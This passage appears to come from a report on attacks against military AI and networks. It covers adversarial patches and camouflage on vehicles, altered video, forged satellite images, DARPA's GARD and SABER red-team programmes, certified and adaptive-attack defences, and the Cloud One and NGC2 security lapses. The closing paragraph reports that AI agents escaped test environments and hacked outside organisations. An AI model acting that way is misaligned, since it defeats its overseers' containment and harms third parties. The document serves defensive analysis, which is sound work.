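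They then printed a patch and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights, the patch never hid the vehicle. How much does that prove? If a patch succeeds with probability p, and each photograph is an independent trial, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)^21. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

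p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

Shrestha and colleagues compare this limit with a simulated success rate of 12.1 per cent, which the photographs do not rule out. The photographs came from only seven poses. If the patch tends to succeed or fail in all photographs of the same pose, there are effectively only seven trials, and the same formula gives a limit of about 35 per cent. The patch's failures are also unsurprising because the test used a box-drawing detector, which the patch had barely affected in simulation.

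### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Several other experiments from 2026 had more success, mostly with patterns that cover a whole vehicle. In *R-PGA* (2026), such a pattern on a 1:24 scale model car reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 91 to 28. The pattern worked best in normal light, where the score was 18, and less well in strong light (30) and low light (36). The camera was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size, which is much closer than a surveillance drone would normally fly.

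*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent with a 1:18 scale model, depending on the type of detector. These rates were lower than in its simulations. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test with an 18-centimetre 3D-printed car in front of projected overhead photographs. The detector missed the car every time, but the sample was small.

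*ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain-coloured patches on aircraft still fooled detectors after printing. The method needs only a detector's output, not its internal details, which makes it more relevant to an enemy who cannot get a copy of the model. But the attacker still needs a detector to practise on, and access to a military one would be hard to get.

DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a programme to build a red team for battlefield AI, states that attacks of this kind "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It adds that most tests take place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. The 2026 experiments don't demonstrate the attacks in operational settings either, because they rely on simulations, scale models and staged photographs. The Russian tyres come closest to a battlefield case, but their effect on weapons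 is unknown.

The lack of public evidence is only a weak reason for confidence, because an army that had fooled an enemy's detector would want to keep it secret, and the enemy might never notice. The National Academies committee warned that physical deception remains possible even when a system's cyber defences are strong, so a military that relies on image recognition should take patches seriously. On present evidence, though, a good decoy is more likely than a printed patch to make it waste a missile.

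### Altered video and forged satellite images

An attacker can also edit the video instead of altering the scene it records. This avoids the difficulties of a patch on a roof, which has to work after printing, in sunlight and from a distance.

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, TNO researchers van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) added a faint pattern to every frame of recordings of tanks, other military vehicles and two civilian vehicles, 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. They intended the pattern to be invisible to an operator, and it changed each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3 per cent. It typically reduced YOLOv3's detection score by more than 95 per cent, even at distances not used to design it.

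This is a much larger effect than any printed patch has had at such distances, but the attacker needs a copy of the model and access to the camera or its video stream. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely to succeed against a well-protected military system, though its consequences could be severe.

Forged satellite images are usually meant to fool people rather than image-recognition software. During the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel, the Tehran Times, an Iranian state-linked newspaper, posted two pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. The first was a real Google Earth image, but of a US naval base in Bahrain. The second was an AI-generated version of it with added damage. The post had more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

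Fact-checkers exposed the forgery in several ways. The vehicles in the first picture stood in exactly the same positions as in a Google Earth image from February 2025. Buildings changed shape between the two pictures. Google's detection tool found a digital watermark showing that Google AI had generated all or part of the second picture, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

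Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed the damage. Such a forgery is harder to dismiss because someone who checks whether an attack took place will find that it did. Its false details could still mislead an analyst about what the attack destroyed.

Another forgery, described by Dawn, was an AI-generated image that supposedly showed an air strike on an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran, implying that the attackers had wasted their weapons on a decoy. Russia has put real painted silhouettes at Engels-2, but the meaningless coordinates printed on this image showed that it was fake.

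Forged images and decoys need different checks. A photograph of a bomber painted on the ground is authentic, so examining the file for signs of editing will find nothing, and a second satellite will photograph the same paint. An infrared or radar image might reveal that the bomber is flat. A second photograph of the same place may be enough to expose a forged image, because it will not show the faked damage.

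That second photograph was often hard to get during the war. The Decoder reports that Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks. Its competitor Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. DW reports that many providers restricted access to keep their images from being used for targeting, but this also made it harder for journalists, and for smaller armed forces that lack their own satellites, to check a suspicious picture.

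## DARPA's work on detecting and withstanding manipulated input

Armed forces have to prepare for adversarial patches and altered video before anyone knows how well they work in a war. Two DARPA research programmes deal with such attacks on AI systems. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which was winding down by 2024, developed defences and ways to test them. SABER, launched in 2025, pays a red team to attack whole vehicles and drones.

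### What GARD built and found

According to DARPA's *GARD*, most earlier defences worked only against particular attacks, and researchers often judged them by simple measures that may have had little to do with security. DARPA wanted defences against whole categories of attack, and harder tests. Teams from IBM, MITRE, Google Research, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies produced a set of public tools, which DARPA (2021) describes:

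- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library of attacks and defences for people who build models. It existed before GARD, and the programme expanded it.
- Armory is a testbed for people who evaluate models. They run a defence against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether it still works.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors in the real world.
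- The Self-Study repository contains defences that Google Research knew to be broken, so that people could practise finding the faults.

The broken defences were useful because the mistake behind them was common. DARPA reported that developers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, then found that it failed when an attack changed slightly. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that he did not expect anyone to find "one defense that will be perfect forever". He hoped developers would share a toolkit, so that when a new attack appeared, somebody would write a defence and everyone could download it. This approach suits a commercial website better than a weapon, which a military may have to retest after each update.

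GARD's research was public, and an enemy can download the attacks in the toolbox too. DARPA accepted this because it thought open testing would improve the defences, as it had in cryptography. Draper also wanted to protect civilian systems, such as self-driving cars, which an enemy could use to block a city's roads.

In March 2024, Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said that the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Turek called the defences state of the art, but that is little evidence of how well they would protect a particular drone.

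### What the main defences assume

Developers can train a model on attacked images that carry the correct labels, so that it learns to recognize a truck with a patch on its roof. But the enemy's patches may not resemble the ones in training, and *IPG* (2025) warns that the model may resist only the patches it has seen. Covering every possibility is impractical for object detectors, because a patch can appear in a vast number of positions and each new patch takes computing time to generate.

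Another defence finds the patch and blanks it out before the model processes the picture. The model can often identify the truck from what remains. This depends on the patch looking different from ordinary scenery and on the enemy being unable to fool the software that searches for it. If that software mistakes a real feature for a patch, it may blank out something the model needs.

A system can also compare sensors. A printed pattern changes a roof's colours but may barely affect its heat or radar echo. If the camera's model reports bare ground where the radar detects a large metal object, the system can alert the operator. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong. It also assumes that both sensors observe the same place at nearly the same time, and that the enemy has fooled only one. A decoy with a heater and a metal frame might fool both heat sensors and radar.

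### A guarantee against small patches

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a certain size can change the model's answer on a given picture. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a well-known one, which never has to find the patch. It covers different parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the answer changes. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs with 36 mask positions:

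1. The software covers one square of the picture and runs the model, then repeats this for all 36 positions. The squares overlap, so at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.
2. If all 36 answers agree, the software accepts that answer.
3. If they disagree, the software takes each minority answer and adds a second mask in every position. It accepts a minority answer that never changes.
4. If every minority answer changes at some point, the software accepts the majority answer.

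To certify a clean picture, developers check that the model gives the right label under every single mask and every pair of masks:

36 single masks + (36 × 35)/2 pairs = 666 checks

If the picture passes and an enemy then adds a patch, the mask that hides the patch leaves only clean parts of the picture visible. The model therefore gives the right label, and still gives it after any second mask. Step 3 rejects a wrong minority answer, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right label. The software therefore gets the sign right whatever the enemy has printed on the patch.

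Saxena and colleagues assumed one square patch that covered 2.4 per cent of the picture. With an ordinary model, the defence certified almost nothing. Each mask has to be larger than the patch and covered about 9 per cent of the picture, which was enough to hide the digits that distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign. In a smaller model that they also tested, the error rate was about 3 per cent with a mask near the edge and 50 to 59 per cent with a mask over the centre, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed limit signs.

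They then retrained the models on pictures that already had masks, often over the centre. The table shows the larger model's results on 2,000 test pictures.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean pictures, with the defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified against any 2.4% patch | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct on attacked pictures, without the defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
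| Correct on attacked pictures, with the defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

Adding the defence made the model with ordinary training slightly worse under attack, but it helped the model with the new training. The 60 per cent figure matters more to a military than the 85.7 per cent because it is a minimum. The 85.7 per cent comes from patches that targeted the undefended model. An attacker who designed patches against the defence might push accuracy lower, but not below 60 per cent on those pictures.

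The training may teach a model to rely on cues that are unreliable on other roads. A model that can name a speed limit with the digits mostly covered must be using something else in the picture. Saxena and colleagues also added their patches digitally and trained each model only once.

The proof covers only the attack it describes. A guarantee for one 2.4 per cent patch would not apply to the 4 per cent patches that TNO tried on aircraft, to a bomber with 20 tyres on each wing, to a pattern painted over a whole vehicle or to a faint change in every pixel. The proof is also for a classifier, which names one object in a picture, whereas a surveillance drone needs a detector, which finds many. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which provably defends against patches that hide objects and reduces performance on clean pictures by less than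 1 per cent. DetectorGuard's guarantee also holds only for the objects it can certify and the kind of patch it assumes.

Running a model up to 666 times on each picture is also a heavy load for a drone's computer. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a method that uses a single round of masks, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of the square of that number. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it certified 75.5 per cent of pictures against a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, compared with 62.1 per cent for the older method. The method still assumes one rectangular patch of known size.

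### When the attacker adapts

Researchers often test a defence against attacks that existed before it. But an enemy who knows about the defence can design an adaptive attack, which is meant to fool the model and get past the defence at the same time. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers looked for the weak point in each of thirteen published defences and got past them all. They concluded that the original tests had made the defences look stronger than they were, not that the underlying ideas were worthless.

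Five years later, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks could still substantially bypass existing patch defences. SAC, a defence that finds and removes patches, was easy to bypass, but another, PAD, held up well. Defences with a random element also did better, because the attacker cannot predict exactly what they will do to a picture.

These tests may understate how well defences would work in a war, because the attacker usually has the model and the defence on a laptop and can try thousands of variations. An enemy in the field might get one attempt and never learn whether it worked. But armies lose drones, and a captured drone may contain both the model and its defence. A military can't count on secrecy for the whole life of a weapon, so it should test defences against an attacker who knows them, then separately measure how hard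 that knowledge is to get. SABER is an attempt to measure that difficulty.

### How SABER tests whole systems

At a briefing for companies, Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army officer who manages SABER, set out its hypothesis that a red team with the latest physical, AI, cyber and electronic warfare techniques can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). He said nobody had combined all four kinds of attack in this way.

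Combining the techniques matters because one can remove an obstacle to another. An intruder on the network might steal the copy of the enemy's model that a patch designer usually lacks, and electronic interference might disable a second sensor that might otherwise expose the patch. Testing the model alone would miss both possibilities. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, says that the red team will receive no passwords or copies of the model in advance and will have to cope with glare, weather and changing angles. The team may attack anything from the sensors to the training data, as long as the attack works through the AI rather than, for example, taking over a vehicle's steering directly.

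SABER has four stages over 24 months. The first is four months of planning, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. Two nine-month exercises follow, and the last two months are for writing up the lessons.

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar (laser ranging), radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal |
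| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Experiments | Months 1, 3, 6 and 9 | Months 1, 3, 6 and 9 |

Each experiment lasts at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will work with different amounts of information about its target, from full access to almost none. That should help show how much an enemy gains by stealing a model, which most laboratory studies cannot do.

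DARPA scores the red team with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. The first experiment sets a baseline, and DARPA wants R to be 10, 20 and 40 per cent higher in the next three.

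The score can improve without the attack becoming more dangerous. Suppose the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 90 per cent of its speed (P = 0.9), and T and C are both 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.7, so R is about 1.43. If the team makes the same attack twice as fast and half as expensive, the sum falls to 0.5 and R rises to 2. This meets the 40 per cent target, although the vehicle slows no further. Readers of the results will therefore need to see P separately to judge the attack's effect on the vehicle's speed.

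The design also makes the hypothesis hard to test cleanly. The baseline comes from the red team's first encounter with a vehicle. By the ninth month the team has better tools but also knows the vehicle much better, so it might have improved even with only the old tools. A separate team attacking the same vehicle for the same nine months without the new techniques would show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

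DARPA says that SABER is meant to assess vulnerabilities and "is not interested in defense". It leaves repairs to others, although the red team will share what it learns with the teams that built the vehicles. Bastian's partners include the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command, which could continue the tests after the programme ends.

DARPA planned to start work in November 2025, and three contracts are known from 2026. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million to develop attack techniques. Lockheed Martin's contract, from the same month, is worth up to $4.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029*. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company that works on physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract.

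DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results by early December 2026. If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the first exercise would run until about March 2027. The results may stay secret even then, because SABER is classified and DARPA reviews anything its researchers want to publish. There is good reason not to publish ways to defeat army vehicles, but outsiders will have much less chance to check SABER's conclusions than they had with GARD, where they were able to find the flaws in its defences because the programme was open.

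### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a drone's software includes a detector that raises an alarm when an image looks manipulated. It catches 90 per cent of manipulated images and gives a false alarm on 2 per cent of clean ones. If 1 image in 1,000 is manipulated, then 100,000 images will include 100 manipulated ones and 99,900 clean ones:

True alarms = 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

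Share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3%

An operator who treated every alarm as an attack would be wrong about 96 times in 100, because clean images far outnumber manipulated ones, just as friendly flights outnumbered missiles in 2003. The detector still has some use, since an image that sets it off is 43 times as likely to be manipulated as an average image.

A second check of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first. It would confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms and only about 40 of the 1,998 false ones:

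81 / (81 + 40) ≈ 67%

The price is that the two checks together catch 81 of the 100 manipulated images instead of 90.

The result also depends on how often the enemy manipulates images. If intelligence suggests that 1 image in 20 from one valley is manipulated, a single alarm there is right about 70 per cent of the time. A commander should therefore take the same alarm more seriously where manipulation is more common.

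It is hard to make two checks independent. Two detectors trained on the same images may both mistake sun glare for a patch, and dirt on a camera lens affects every model that uses that camera. The table shows what happens if the second check still confirms 90 per cent of true alarms but also confirms more of the first check's false alarms.

| Share of false alarms that the second check repeats | Share of double alarms that are right |
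|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 67% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 50% | 7.5% |

Even a modest overlap in what the two checks miss removes most of the benefit of using both. An enemy can also create an overlap on purpose by designing a patch that gets past both checks.

The United States had an early lesson in this from its nuclear warning system. In November 1979, screens at the Pentagon, the headquarters of the US bomber force and NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. All the screens took their data from the same NORAD computer, which was displaying a simulated attack, so their agreement was not independent evidence of an attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that these had detected nothing. In June 1980 a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put false missile counts on screens at other command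 posts, and bomber crews started their engines, though the sensors had again detected no missiles.

Several command posts showing the same picture counted as only one piece of evidence. The radars and satellites were a useful check because they collected their own data and the fault occurred at a later stage.

### What to do with a suspect image

The following order is a synthesis based on these calculations and the earlier cases, not an official military procedure.

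1. **Hold action on that detection.** The operator should not fire at the object, or declare the road empty, because of this image alone. The rest of the system keeps working. With 20 false alarms in every 1,000 clean images, a unit that shut everything down at each alarm would hardly ever have its drone in use, and an enemy could disable the drone by setting off alarms.
2. **Look with another sensor.** Radar or a thermal camera is best. If neither is available, another drone can look from the side, since the roof patches in the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues never worked at steep angles. A person should also look at the original picture, because many patches that fool a model do not fool people.
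3. **Preserve the image.** The software should save the unprocessed picture as soon as the alarm sounds, together with the model's version, its output and the readings of other sensors. Investigators need the original because compression can remove the faint patterns that they are looking for.
4. **Warn units that use the same model.** This should wait until another sensor has confirmed the problem, or units will receive so many false warnings that they ignore them. The warning should describe the object, the model version and what operators should do. The vague message about "very long run times" that Patriot crews received in 1991 is a good example of what to avoid.
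5. **Suspend the function if the pattern recurs.** If several trucks with similar markings disappear from the model's output, the drone should stop labelling trucks and send plain video. Its navigation can continue if it does not depend on the same model.

A commander needs to decide in advance what counts as a recurring pattern. With two independent checks, 1,000 clean images produce an average of 0.4 false double alarms. If these occur at random, the chance of three or more is:

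1 − e^(−0.4) × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4²/2) ≈ 0.8%

Three double alarms in 1,000 images would therefore be reasonable grounds for suspending the function. The alarms should come from different objects, though, because false alarms are not always random. One shiny roof that the drone passes repeatedly could cause all three.

The order is much harder to follow when time is short. For an air defence crew with only a minute to decide, the system would have to compare its sensor readings continuously, before any alarm, and show the crew where the readings differ. The order also doesn't help with manipulated images that never cause an alarm. Units can find some of those only by having people check a random sample of the images the software classifies as normal.

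The second look may also reveal that the problem is in the video and that there is no patch in the scene to find. If the drone's own recording shows a truck and the video on the operator's screen does not, an intruder in the unit's network has probably altered the video on its way to the operator.

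## Intrusions into the networks that military AI runs on

Armed forces now run many of their video, mapping and targeting systems on shared networks, so one break-in can affect several of them. An intruder who can alter a drone's video might also delete a friendly unit from a map, change a target's coordinates or lock everyone out.

### The Cloud One breach

Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform, runs the service's software on computers belonging to Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Its lead engineer, quoted in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*, said that setting up one secure platform saved each application's owners from repeating the work. The applications that rely on the platform are also exposed to its weaknesses.

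Reuters revealed on 27 November 2026 that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the US Air Force's flagship computing platform. The story, republished by The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), cites an anonymous source who said the hackers used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane, the software administrators use to run the whole platform. This access could in theory have let them check which aircraft were fit to fly, but the source did not know whether they had. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they stole anything.

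No published report says that the hackers affected an AI system. But Cloud One hosts Cloud-Based Command and Control, which combines air defence radar and other data from across North America. Cloud One also hosts a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Even a sound AI model could give bad advice if it used such data after an intruder had changed them.

A source who spoke to the Associated Press was much less worried. In ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), the source called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any mission-critical or classified system, and said that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had mitigated the threat. The two accounts are compatible, since hackers can reach a control plane and do little with it. But no one can be sure that they did little unless the platform kept good records. Nicolas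 Chaillan, a former Air Force software chief, doubts that it did. "They had no way to even track the incident properly," he said in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). Chaillan has criticized the service since leaving in 2021, and he may not know what records it keeps now.

The dates are also uncertain. The Associated Press source said the hackers got in early in 2026, while two of Reuters' sources said people upgrading the system found them within the past month or so. If both are right, the hackers went undetected for at least seven months. Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026), a roundup written with AI tools, relays another report that contractors found the breach earlier in the year during maintenance. In every account, people found the breach while doing other work on the platform. In 2023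 Cloud One's leaders had boasted of a "100% success rate" against attempted break-ins, but they could only count the attempts they noticed.

After the discovery, the Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to those already there, according to Reuters' sources. Some users lost their administrator rights. Blocking updates makes sense if an intruder might use them to spread altered software, but it also prevented staff from fixing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities, which may have left the platform more exposed to another break-in.

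### The Army prototype memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army project to put maps, messages, plans and sensor data into one system. It uses Anduril's Lattice software, which also ran the drone boats that idled in May 2025. AI is meant to help commanders make "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*.

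Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype in July 2025, with partners including the data analysis company Palantir. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. The press obtained it a month later. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story, describes the main findings:

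- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy might gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

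Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which doesn't address the findings about other companies' applications. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks.

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, was more specific in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). He said the first prototype had lacked some of Lattice's existing features, and that the company had since switched them all on. This suggests the fix was fairly easy, but it also supports Chiulli's description of the prototype as he found it. Soldiers were using the system in live artillery exercises by mid-September, and the public replies do not show whether the missing protections were on by then.

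Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected that Chiulli should have raised the matter in conversation instead of writing a memo. A conversation might well have been quicker, but a written list of flaws lets someone check later which ones the developers fixed, and it helps investigators if an enemy gets in.

The Army has since expanded the project. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer, under a contract worth up to $20 billion (DefenseScoop, 2026). Officials told reporters that they now scan and review every application before it enters the system (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). During a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for signs of a break-in. If the 2025 prototype really kept no logs, this is a large improvement.

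### The stages of handling an incident

The Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (CJCSM 6510.01B, 2012) divides the US military's response to a break-in into six stages: detection, preliminary analysis, preliminary response, full analysis, response and recovery, and post-incident analysis. The Department of Defense instruction *Cyber Incident Response* (2023) groups similar work into four stages, starting with preparation.

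The manual covers routine incidents and leaves further guidance for a crisis or active hostilities to US Cyber Command. A unit under fire may therefore depend on orders it has not practised.

Suppose a brigade has an AI-assisted command system that suggests which gun should fire at which target, and an application for ordering spare parts starts opening target lists. The following steps illustrate how the manual's stages could apply, but they are not instructions from the manual.

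To detect an intrusion, defenders need to know what is normal for the system. Software can flag an application that opens target lists for the first time, but only if the system logs what each application does. Comparing the AI model's file with a trusted copy would reveal a replaced model, but it would not reveal an intruder who leaves the model alone and changes the coordinates it receives.

In the preliminary analysis, staff have to decide whether the incident is an attack, because the application's maker may have released an update that evening with a badly chosen setting. They do not need the full answer yet, and it is more urgent to find out whether the application can change target lists or only read them.

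The preliminary response limits the damage while the facts are still unclear. Staff could disconnect the application, cancel its passwords and save a copy of the computer's memory. In an AI-assisted system, the planning software may already have used false data, so staff should also tell the gun crews which recommendations are in doubt, starting with those made at the earliest time the intruder could have changed anything.

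The full analysis establishes how the intruder got in, what else they reached and what they changed. If they shifted one target's recorded position by 500 metres, the error may have spread to the map, the plan and an order to fire. Analysts can trace it only if the system recorded which data went into each recommendation. They must also check for damage to the model itself, which is harder to find.

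Recovery means removing the intruder, fixing the vulnerability and restoring the service. The manual separately lists recovery without a technical analysis, which a unit might have to attempt when it needs the system back within the hour. The unit then risks reinstalling the same vulnerable software and letting the intruder return. A sensible order is to replace the passwords first, then restore the data and finally turn the AI's recommendations back on, since a sound model is no use with false data. Officers could compare the AI's suggestions with their own for a while before relying on them.

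The post-incident analysis should lead to changes, such as denying the spare parts application access to target lists. The unit may also have a duty to report what happened. If a contractor runs the system, it may hold much of the evidence, and the 2023 instruction requires contracts to state clearly what vendors must do after an incident. Cloud One shows why such terms are needed. Leidos told DefenseScoop that it took over as the main contractor in May 2026, although Reuters puts the change in 2025. If the hackers entered early in 2026 and Leidos has the date right, the main contractor changed between the break-in and its discovery.

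### Cutting off an attacker or watching

Immediately disconnecting an attacker stops whatever they are doing through that connection, but it also alerts them, and they may return through an account the defenders haven't found. Watching for a few days first can reveal more of these accounts, but gives the attacker more time to do harm.

Suppose an attacker controls five accounts, and the defenders have an 80 per cent chance of finding each on the first day. A week of watching raises this to 95 per cent. If the chances are independent, the probability of finding all five is:

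First day: 0.80⁵ ≈ 33%

After another week: 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The cost of waiting depends on how likely the attacker is to do serious harm each day:

At 3 per cent a day: 1 − 0.97⁷ ≈ 19% over the week

At 20 per cent a day: 1 − 0.80⁷ ≈ 79% over the week

Delaying the removal of an intruder may be worthwhile if they are a patient spy, but it is reckless if they are preparing to disrupt tomorrow's attack. Defenders rarely know which they are facing. The numbers here are also invented, but a commander can still ask what the intruder can change. An intruder who can only read old maintenance records may be worth watching. One who can alter target lists should lose access at once, even if the defenders then never learn the full extent of the breach, because a single false entry may get people killed.

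In between, defenders can quietly make the target lists read-only or move the attacker to a copy of the system that contains false information. The manual's list of tools includes deception projects on the department's networks. Such measures take skilled people and time to prepare, and a brigade in the field may have neither.

Anyone with access to Cloud One's control plane would probably have noticed the measures that Reuters' sources described, which stopped updates and took away administrators' rights. It is unclear from the reports whether investigators watched the hackers before these measures began.

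### Isolating a system or keeping the mission running

The 2023 instruction directs the department to contain incidents so that they do no further damage to its systems or the missions they support. These aims can conflict, since disconnecting a command system protects the network but may stop an artillery battery from receiving targets.

Isolating one service can also affect more systems than planned. After a leak of personal and health data, the Air Force said it would block SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, across the force. Cyber Daily reports that it also shut down the messaging service Teams and disabled dashboards in the data tool Power BI, because both relied on SharePoint. Before approving the isolation of a service, a commander should therefore know what else depends on it.

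Isolating a single application, as the Army did in its recent test, costs much less. But NGC2 has more than 40 applications, and frequent false alarms would still be a problem. If the monitoring tools wrongly quarantined each application once every 100 days on average, 40 applications would produce:

40 × 1/100 = 0.4 false quarantines a day, or nearly three a week

That is tolerable if the application orders spare parts, but could be dangerous if it checks that no friendly aircraft is in the path of an artillery shell. Soldiers tested this kind of check with the NGC2 prototype in October 2025. If they lose it during a battle, they must stop firing the guns or do the check by radio.

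Commanders can settle most of this in advance. They could let software isolate the spare parts application automatically but require an officer's approval to disconnect the airspace check. For the shared data layer, which many applications need, the plan should also name who decides when the brigade's commander is out of contact. The case for disconnecting is strongest for the systems through which an intruder could do the most damage, but soldiers often need those systems most, so a good backup makes the choice easier.

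### Working by voice, paper and local copies

During the Army's 2026 exercise in the Mojave Desert, connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of NGC2. Others kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their new tablets, according to Axios. The whiteboards would also have worked during a break-in, though that wasn't why the soldiers kept them.

Each function needs its own backup, as these illustrations show.

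| Function | Backup | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Map of friendly forces | Radio reports, marked on a whiteboard with the time | Positions are minutes or hours old |
| Airspace check before artillery fires | A radio call to the airspace controller | The guns fire less often |
| Target list | A copy saved before the break-in | New targets are missing |
| Fuel and ammunition records | The last printed list, updated by radio | Errors build up until someone counts again |

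Manual work cannot match the system's speed. Only one person can speak at a time on a shared radio channel, so if each position report takes 15 seconds, 120 vehicles take 30 minutes to report. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be 15 kilometres away before its next report. Staff therefore have to decide which reports they can do without, such as those from parked supply trucks, and that is much easier before a battle.

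A backup is useful only if it predates the intruder's changes. If hackers were in a network for seven months, last night's backup may contain their false entries. An older backup is more likely to be clean but less likely to be current, so units should keep several from different dates, including some that the network cannot reach, and check important entries against another source.

Rehearsing the backup shows whether it works. The radio channel may be too crowded, the printed map may cover the wrong area, or the only sergeant who knows the paper procedure may have left. Crews also need to practise going back to the computers. Someone has to enter hundreds of handwritten changes into the restored system, and until they do, its map may look more trustworthy than the whiteboard but be less accurate.

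Soldiers who practise with paper maps have less time to train on the new system. Anduril said that in the September 2025 artillery exercise, crews using older methods struggled with delays while crews using its software fired in seconds. Anduril was describing its own product, but if its claim is roughly right, a unit that falls back on the old methods will be at a serious disadvantage. The delays will be worse for a crew that has never used those methods, which is a reason to practise them. The Army also hopes NGC2 will allow smaller command posts, which are harder for an enemy to find. Smaller posts have fewer people to answer radios and update a whiteboard, so the Army should rehearse the old methods with the smaller staff.

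### Faster attackers

AI gives defenders less time to make these choices. Experts who spoke to DefenseScoop after the Cloud One breach warned that slow detection could do more harm when hackers use AI. According to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), AI agents can find and exploit vulnerabilities faster than people can, and several AI companies have disclosed that their own agents escaped from test environments and hacked outside organizations.

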